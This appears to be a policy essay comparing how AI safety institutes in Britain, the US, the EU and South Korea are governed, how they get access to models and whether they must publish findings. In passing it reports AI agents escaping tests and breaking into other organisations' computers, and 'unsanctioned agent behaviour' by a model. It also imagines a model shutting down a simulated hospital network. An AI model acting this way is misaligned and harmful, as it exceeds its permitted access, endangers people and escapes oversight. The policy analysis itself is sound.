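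On 22 September Anthropic launched Claude Opus 5.5, and OpenAI launched GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna. Politico then reported that the White House had asked both companies to hold new models back from AISI until American agencies had reviewed them. Kelly (2026), relaying the story in *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models*, writes that the request came from the Office of the National Cyber Director and that a senior official called it standing policy for every new frontier model. A British official confirmed the report to Bloomberg, in an article republished by Business Standard. Sean Cairncross, who ran the Office of the National Cyber Director, had reportedly helped to stop CAISI from publishing in June. His staff were now apparently deciding when AISI, CAISI's British counterpart, could test new models.

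On 12 October the AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, announced that AISI was evaluating the latest generation of models, including Google's Gemini 4 Argon. The British government had worked with developers and the American government beforehand, according to WAM's *Britain steps up national defences against growing AI risks* (2026). Narayan named only Google's model, and Google wasn't one of the two companies in Politico's story, so his statement didn't establish that AISI now had everything it had missed. He admitted that a country relying on someone else's technology had to be "clear-eyed about the permanence of any outcome".

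During those weeks AISI had no enforceable deadline and could not go to court. Ministers had to negotiate on its behalf, and the public learned what was happening mostly from leaks.

A British law on testing would have solved only part of the problem. Parliament can't make an American company export a model that the American government wants to keep at home. It could ban the company from selling the model in Britain until AISI had tested it, but that would only influence a company that wants to sell there, and Anthropic wasn't offering Mythos 5.1 outside America. The law would have more effect on a model meant for the general public.

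### Does voluntary access make an institute cautious?

Nobody has shown that AISI softens its statements to keep its access, so this is an inference from its incentives. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the director values access to a developer's next model ten times as much as the public benefit of wording one finding bluntly. She should choose milder words if she thinks bluntness raises the chance of losing access by more than 10 percentage points. The developer doesn't have to threaten her, and she may not notice she is making the calculation.

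American policy explains Anthropic's decision to withhold Mythos 5.1 from AISI in 2026 better than retaliation does. ITPro notes that, not long before the decision, AISI had published a blog post about "unsanctioned agent behaviour" by Mythos 5. But Anthropic had reportedly withheld the new model from every organisation outside the United States, including ones that had published nothing about it.

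AISI didn't obviously become gentler afterwards either. Its directors told Burnham in November that current safety techniques had significant limitations. This is limited evidence, because the passages Burnham read out didn't single out any developer, and the heads of Anthropic and OpenAI were giving similar warnings. An institute worried about access has much more reason to soften a finding about one company's next product than a general warning.

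Mint's *AI oversight*, an opinion column from September, describes AISI staff who have signed strict non-disclosure agreements but discuss their concerns in private. Many of them want more government intervention. Their private views are therefore stronger than their public ones, but the rules on civil servants and commercial secrets would keep them just as quiet in public even if access were guaranteed.

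An outsider could look for softening by comparing AISI's reports on open-weight models, which it can test without permission, with its reports on closed ones. If readers who didn't know which model was which found the language about closed models consistently milder for similar failures, that would suggest softening. The comparison wouldn't reveal findings that AISI had left out.

Developers also have reasons not to retaliate. The tests find flaws they would rather fix before release, and shutting out a critic may make a company look as if it has something to hide. The incentive to soften criticism therefore exists but may not be very strong. It will vary with how easily a developer could blame a refusal on somebody else, as two could in September because of the White House's request.

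### Europe's qualified alerts

The EU's AI Act gives different groups the jobs of raising an alarm and acting on it. Under Article 68, the European Commission selects a scientific panel of independent experts. A Commission regulation of March 2025 allows up to 60 members, on renewable two-year terms. Members must be independent of AI developers, publish their interests, and take no instructions from anyone about their work for the panel.

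Under Article 90, the panel may send the AI Office a "qualified alert" if it has reason to suspect that a general-purpose model (one that can do many kinds of task) poses a concrete and identifiable risk at EU level, or that it meets the Act's conditions for "systemic risk", the category with the strictest duties. The alert must identify a contact at the developer and set out the facts and reasons. It may include information that the panel gathered on its own initiative, without waiting for officials to ask.

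"Reason to suspect" is a low standard of proof. The AISI directors had to decide for themselves how much evidence justified a warning, which Rudner would have called a value judgement. European legislators made part of that judgement in advance by deciding that a well-founded suspicion is enough. A panel member whose alarm turns out to be false can therefore cite the Act in their defence.

After an alert, the AI Office can use the Commission's powers over developers:

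- Article 91 lets it demand documents and information.
- Article 92 lets it evaluate the model itself, with access through a programming interface or to the source code.
- Article 93 lets it request measures to reduce the risk, and even the model's withdrawal from the market.
- Article 101 allows fines of up to 3 per cent of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

The Commission has been able to enforce these provisions since 2 August 2026. But Article 90 says only that it "may" use its powers after an alert. The Act doesn't require officials to tell the panel why they did nothing, whereas the US Transportation Secretary must respond to an NTSB recommendation. The Act also doesn't require anyone to publish alerts, so outsiders can't easily tell whether the panel has sent none or officials have ignored them.

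The Act applies to models that a developer places on the EU market, so the EU has the same difficulty as Britain when an American company keeps a model in the United States. Business Standard's *Anthropic gives EU access to Mythos months after model's release* (2026) reports that the EU's cybersecurity agency, ENISA, received Mythos 5 in September, more than three months after Anthropic first signalled that it would give the agency access. ENISA did not receive Mythos 5.1. The agency is separate from the AI Office and has none of the powers above, so it had to bargain over the type and scope of its access, much as AISI does.

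### South Korea's institute under a minister

South Korea's AI Basic Act shows that a body can have a statutory basis without being independent. Article 12, as the National Assembly passed it in December 2024, lets the science minister operate an AI safety institute. The tasks it lists include analysing risks, studying safety policy, developing test methods and standards, and working with other countries. A presidential decree can add more. Article 12 still covers the institute in the amended text from the Ministry of Science and ICT (2026).

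The Stimson Center's *South Korea's AI Basic Act* points out that the institute had already opened in November 2024, a month before the Act passed. The Act gave it a firmer legal basis and left it answerable to the minister. Article 12 as passed set no term for the head, required no publication and gave the institute no power to demand a model. Under Article 40, the minister can demand documents from a company that may have broken the Act. The institute's "safety policy research" could easily lead to a recommendation, but the institute has no right to publish one against the minister's wishes.

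### The American bills

Congress still has not formally authorised CAISI, as FedScoop's *Bipartisan ‘Great American AI Act’ draft proposes new federal AI governance framework* explains. H.R. 9363 has advanced furthest of the bills that would do so. Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, introduced it on 18 June 2026, two weeks after the executive order that preceded CAISI's halt. The House science committee approved it unanimously a week later, according to Roll Call's *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science* (2026). In November, AIP's *AI Security and Innovation Act of 2026* (2026) listed five Republican and two Democratic co-sponsors and no action since the committee's vote.

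The text, in a version of the U.S. House of Representatives' *AI Security and Innovation Act* (2026) from two days before its introduction, would add a section 5304 to an existing AI law. It would rename CAISI the Center for AI Security and Innovation, and these subsections would affect what the center could say:

- Under (b), the Commerce Secretary appoints the director, acting through the head of NIST. The director must have relevant experience but gets no fixed term and no protection from dismissal.
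- Under (c)(1), the director must evaluate advanced American models and those of "foreign adversaries", and must publish standards, guidelines and best practices. Developers take part in tests by voluntary agreement.
- Under (c)(3), the director joins any White House process on AI policy that involves several agencies, and may send assessments and recommendations directly to the National Security Council and the President's science office.
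- Under (c)(5), the director may publish an evaluation "as the Director determines appropriate".
- Under (e), nobody may make public the information that a developer provides unless the developer consents. Governments may not use it to regulate the developer's related activities.
- Under (k), the whole section expires after five years.

The director would therefore have to publish advice to developers but would only be allowed, not required, to publish test results. One might have expected the opposite, since advice is further from measurement. The drafters were probably concerned about secrecy, because test results could reveal how to attack a particular model and guidelines rarely do.

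Subsection (e) could give developers a veto over publishing the center's findings. If a developer lends the center an unreleased model and the center finds a flaw in it, the test result is the center's own work, but the developer could argue that publishing it discloses information about the model. The text doesn't settle this. A cautious director would ask for consent each time, and developers would refuse most often when the results were bad.

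Like Lutnick's 2025 announcement, the bill also gives the center two aims that conflict. The activities listed in (a)(2) include both measuring the risks of AI and ensuring continued American leadership in it.

The center's budget would be up to $20 million a year through 2032, at least twice its 2026 allocation, but Congress would still have to provide the money every year. Roll Call reports that Obernolte himself called the sum insufficient and proposed an amendment to raise it to $100 million, then withdrew it because nobody yet knew the right figure. Because the center would depend on Congress for annual funding and its legal existence would end after five years, it would have to consider how Congress will react to its reports.

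Another bill, the Future of AI Innovation Act (S. 3952), would authorise CAISI to promote voluntary standards, according to the Office of Senator Todd Young's *Young, Cantwell Reintroduce Future of AI Innovation Act* (2026). The Senate has not acted on it since it was introduced in February. A much longer discussion draft, the U.S. House of Representatives' *Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026* (2026), covered CAISI in section 102. It too would have let the Commerce Secretary choose the director, according to Nextgov's *Lawmakers propose AI framework that would preempt state laws for 3 years* (2026).

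Obernolte and Lori Trahan, the draft's Democratic co-author, later split the draft into 11 bills. *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (Saxena, 2026) reports that none had reached the House floor by mid-September, though Obernolte hoped to recombine them for a vote in December. A related bill, the FRONTIER Act (H.R. 9925), was still waiting for a hearing. It would require large developers to publish information about their models, report serious incidents and submit to independent audits. The public would then learn some of the facts even if CAISI published nothing.

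The American AI Security Act would give an intelligence agency, the NSA, compulsory access to AI models. Josh Gottheimer, a Democrat, and Mike Lawler, a Republican, introduced the bill on 10 November, and it is before two House committees. According to MeriTalk's *Gottheimer Pushes Mandatory AI Reviews, CISA Resources*, developers would have to give the NSA their most powerful models before release, along with information about training, safety tests and deployment plans. The NSA would have 30 days to review a model, or 60 with an extension, and developers would generally have to carry out its recommendations before deployment. If the government missed its deadline, developers could deploy the model.

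A fourth approach resembles the NTSB's. The ROOT CAUSE Act, a House bill from November, would set up a board to investigate major cyber incidents, including attacks involving AI, and suggest ways to prevent more. According to ExecutiveGov's *House Republicans Introduce Bills to Address AI Cyberthreats*, the board would have no power to regulate, would need a majority vote to open an investigation, and would have to publish its criteria for choosing cases. Publishing the criteria would make it harder to accuse the board of picking cases that embarrass one party.

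Any of these bills that Congress hasn't passed by 3 January 2027 will lapse, and supporters will have to start again in a House with a Democratic majority. H.R. 9363 has backers in both parties, so somebody will probably reintroduce it and could change its clauses on publication and consent.

### Promises and questions in Britain

In November 2024 Peter Kyle told a Financial Times conference that he would legislate the following year to make developers' voluntary testing agreements binding, but no such law followed. He also promised to turn AISI into an arm's-length body, which carries out public work at some distance from ministers.

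In July 2025, an MP asked whether AISI would get statutory powers. In a written answer titled *AI Security Institute*, Clark (2025), a junior minister, fell back on the government's general view that existing regulators should deal with most AI systems where people use them. In October, a member of the Lords asked about binding regulatory functions. In a reply also titled *AI Security Institute*, Lloyd (2025) stressed AISI's commitment to scientific research.

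In summer 2026, AI agents escaped from tests and broke into other organisations' computers, which reopened the subject. In August Narayan said he would consider regulation to force testing before deployment if it seemed the right mechanism (ITPro, *Reports*). Chi Onwurah, who chairs the Commons science committee, asked him in a letter on 4 September whether voluntary commitments were still sufficient (House of Commons, *AI safety and ARIA governance*, 2026). In October Narayan promised to "legislate wherever necessary". Nuala Polo of the Ada Lovelace Institute replied that his announcement contained no new regulatory power, no timetable and no obligation on developers (ITPro, *UK's AI minister promises greater safeguards*).

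Two proposals reached Parliament that autumn. Mondaq's *Will The UK Change Its Course On AI Regulation?* (2026) describes a private member's bill, drafted by the campaign group ControlAI, to ban artificial superintelligence, and amendments in the Lords to let ministers shut down dangerous AI systems in an emergency. The government rejected the shutdown power. Both proposals concern what ministers or developers may do with dangerous AI, and on Mondaq's account neither would establish AISI in law.

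AISI is also less accountable to Parliament because it has no statute. The Commons business committee asked to meet the institute in July 2026 and got no confirmation until September, when AISI offered a date during the parliamentary recess. Byrne (2026), in *Business and Trade Committee meeting*, told Henry de Zoete that this was not how public institutions should work with Parliament. Committees can press officials to attend, and AISI gave evidence in October, but no law requires it to report to MPs at set times.

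### The legal texts compared

The table omits CAISI's present position because it is close to AISI's. The American column describes a bill, not a law, and the Korean column describes the version of Article 12 passed in 2024.

| | AISI today | H.R. 9363, proposed s. 5304 | South Korea, AI Basic Act | EU AI Act |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Head | No statutory rule on appointment or dismissal | Commerce Secretary appoints; no protection from dismissal: (b) | Article 12 sets no term or protection | Commission selects the panel (Art. 68) and runs the AI Office |
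| Work programme | Ministers decide | Listed duties, plus what the director thinks necessary: (c)(1) | Listed tasks, plus any in a presidential decree (Art. 12) | Listed tasks (Art. 68); the panel may gather information itself (Art. 90) |
| Publication | No duty | Must publish standards; may publish evaluations: (c)(1), (c)(5) | No duty in Art. 12 | No duty to publish alerts |
| Policy advice | No statutory rule | May recommend directly to the White House: (c)(3) | Policy research is a task (Art. 12) | Panel advises the AI Office (Art. 68) |
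| Access to closed models | Voluntary | Voluntary: (c)(1) | None for the institute; the minister can demand documents (Art. 40) | AI Office can demand it (Arts. 91–92), with fines (Art. 101) |

### A finding the minister wants to keep quiet

Suppose an institute tests an unreleased model under an agreement with the developer. In 8 of 10 runs the model shuts down a simulated hospital network, even with its safeguards on. The staff want to publish a warning, but the minister, who is about to announce a large investment by the developer, tells them not to.

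In Britain, AISI's directors can argue with the minister and write to the Prime Minister. They can complain under the Civil Service Code if the minister wants them to mislead someone, but an instruction to stay silent is usually lawful. MPs can ask questions, though officials answer on the minister's behalf. Whistleblowing law protects some disclosures about dangers to health and safety, but not those that break the Official Secrets Act. If the minister and Prime Minister both refuse to let AISI publish, it has no lawful way to do so.

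CAISI's director is currently no better off, as the reported White House order in June showed. H.R. 9363 would help somewhat, because the director could send the result to the National Security Council without going through the Commerce Secretary and would have the legal authority to decide whether to publish it. But the Secretary could dismiss the director, and lawyers disagree about whether a president can make such a decision himself. The developer might also refuse consent under subsection (e). Congress would learn something from the annual report on new capabilities required by subsection (h), but the Secretary writes it, and it could arrive many months after the model's release.

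Under the American AI Security Act, the NSA could make the developer fix the problem before release without telling the public. That would protect hospitals better than a press release, but only if the NSA finished its review in time. An official who wanted to help the developer could let the deadline pass, and outsiders might never know that the review had found a danger.

In South Korea, the institute would report to the minister who wanted silence. The minister could order the developer to supply documents if he suspected a breach of the Act, but Article 12 gives the institute no other public body to approach.

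The EU has no single minister in this position, but a senior Commission official might want to protect the investment. A member of the scientific panel who learned of the danger could ask the panel to send an alert, and the official couldn't lawfully instruct its members not to send one. The alert would put the facts and reasons on record. If the AI Office then used its powers, it would have to inform the European AI Board, where all 27 governments have a representative, which would make the matter much harder to suppress. If the Office did nothing, panel members would still have to keep the developer's information confidential.

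The staff's best chance of getting somebody to act is therefore in the EU, and their best claim to publish would be under H.R. 9363. None of these laws or bills guarantees that the public would hear about the hospital network.

### Statutory independence or a place inside government

A statute that merely names an institute, as South Korea's does, protects the institute's existence more than its freedom to speak publicly. Supporters of statutory independence also want the law to provide a director whom ministers can't easily dismiss, a duty to publish and a right to test AI models. The UK's Office for Budget Responsibility has versions of the first two.

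The best argument for a legal duty to publish is that a minister who wanted silence would have to ask legislators to change the law or risk losing in court. Without going to legislators, ministers removed bias from AISI's remit by announcement, and the White House reportedly halted CAISI's reports by an unpublished directive. The exact wording of the duty matters because the US Supreme Court held in *Norton v. Southern Utah Wilderness Alliance* (2004) that courts can compel an agency to take a specific step that a statute requires, but not one left to its discretion. A judge could enforce "the director shall publish within 60 days", at least if someone with standing sued, but would have almost nothing to enforce if the law said "as the Director determines appropriate".

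A legal right to test models would also remove part of an institute's incentive to soften its findings, because a developer could lawfully withhold its next model from a critical institute only by giving up sales in that market. If an institute must publish every evaluation it completes, publishing an alarming one reveals less about its motives.

People who want to keep AISI inside government can point to November 2026, when the directors' warning reached Burnham on a Sunday and he acted on it the next day. An outside body might have had to wait for a meeting. CNA reports that a White House official made a similar case for bringing CAISI's leaders closer to the administration's decisions, though critics of that move feared that officials would mute findings.

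Secrecy is a second reason for keeping an institute inside government, but it doesn't require giving a minister a hidden veto over what the institute publishes. Institutes test what models could do for someone building a weapon, and intelligence agencies may be slow to share what they know with an independent body. British law already lets an independent official, the Investigatory Powers Commissioner, see some of the most sensitive material in government. The Commissioner, a senior judge, oversees the intelligence agencies' use of surveillance. Under section 234 of the Investigatory Powers Act 2016, the Prime Minister must publish the Commissioner's annual report. The Prime Minister may leave out passages that would harm national security, after consulting the Commissioner, but must tell Parliament that he has done so.

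A more serious objection to legislation is that it can slow an institute down. AISI recruited quickly without an Act of Parliament, and Cavanaugh and Camilleri credit it with drawing top technical people into government on lower salaries than companies pay. H.R. 9363 would let the center hire no more than 15 experts on special pay terms. Obernolte tried to remove the cap in committee and gave up for the time being. A definition written into a statute can also be out of date within a year, although H.R. 9363 avoids this by letting the director define and revise which models count as advanced.

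Legally compelling developers might also damage cooperation. Developers now give institutes access to models with the safeguards turned off, and their engineers help set up the tests. A company that must comply may provide only what the law requires, and do so through its lawyers. The size of this effect is unknown because no AI institute has yet made much use of a power to compel developers. A law could set a minimum and leave developers free to offer more.

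Finally, legislators may write a worse arrangement than the informal one. H.R. 9363 would give developers a right of consent that they now have to negotiate for, and would bar regulators from using the information developers provide to regulate them. U.S. courts may also refuse to protect an institute's director from dismissal, as the ruling on Alvin Brown's removal from the NTSB suggests. A U.S. statute could then give an institute money, a duty to publish and a right of access, but probably not job security for its director.

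Most arguments for keeping AISI inside its department concern private advice, which has to be fast, candid and informed by secret information, while the arguments for independence mainly concern publication. Parliament could leave AISI in the department, where it can brief ministers within hours, and still end ministers' power to decide alone which evaluations the public sees.
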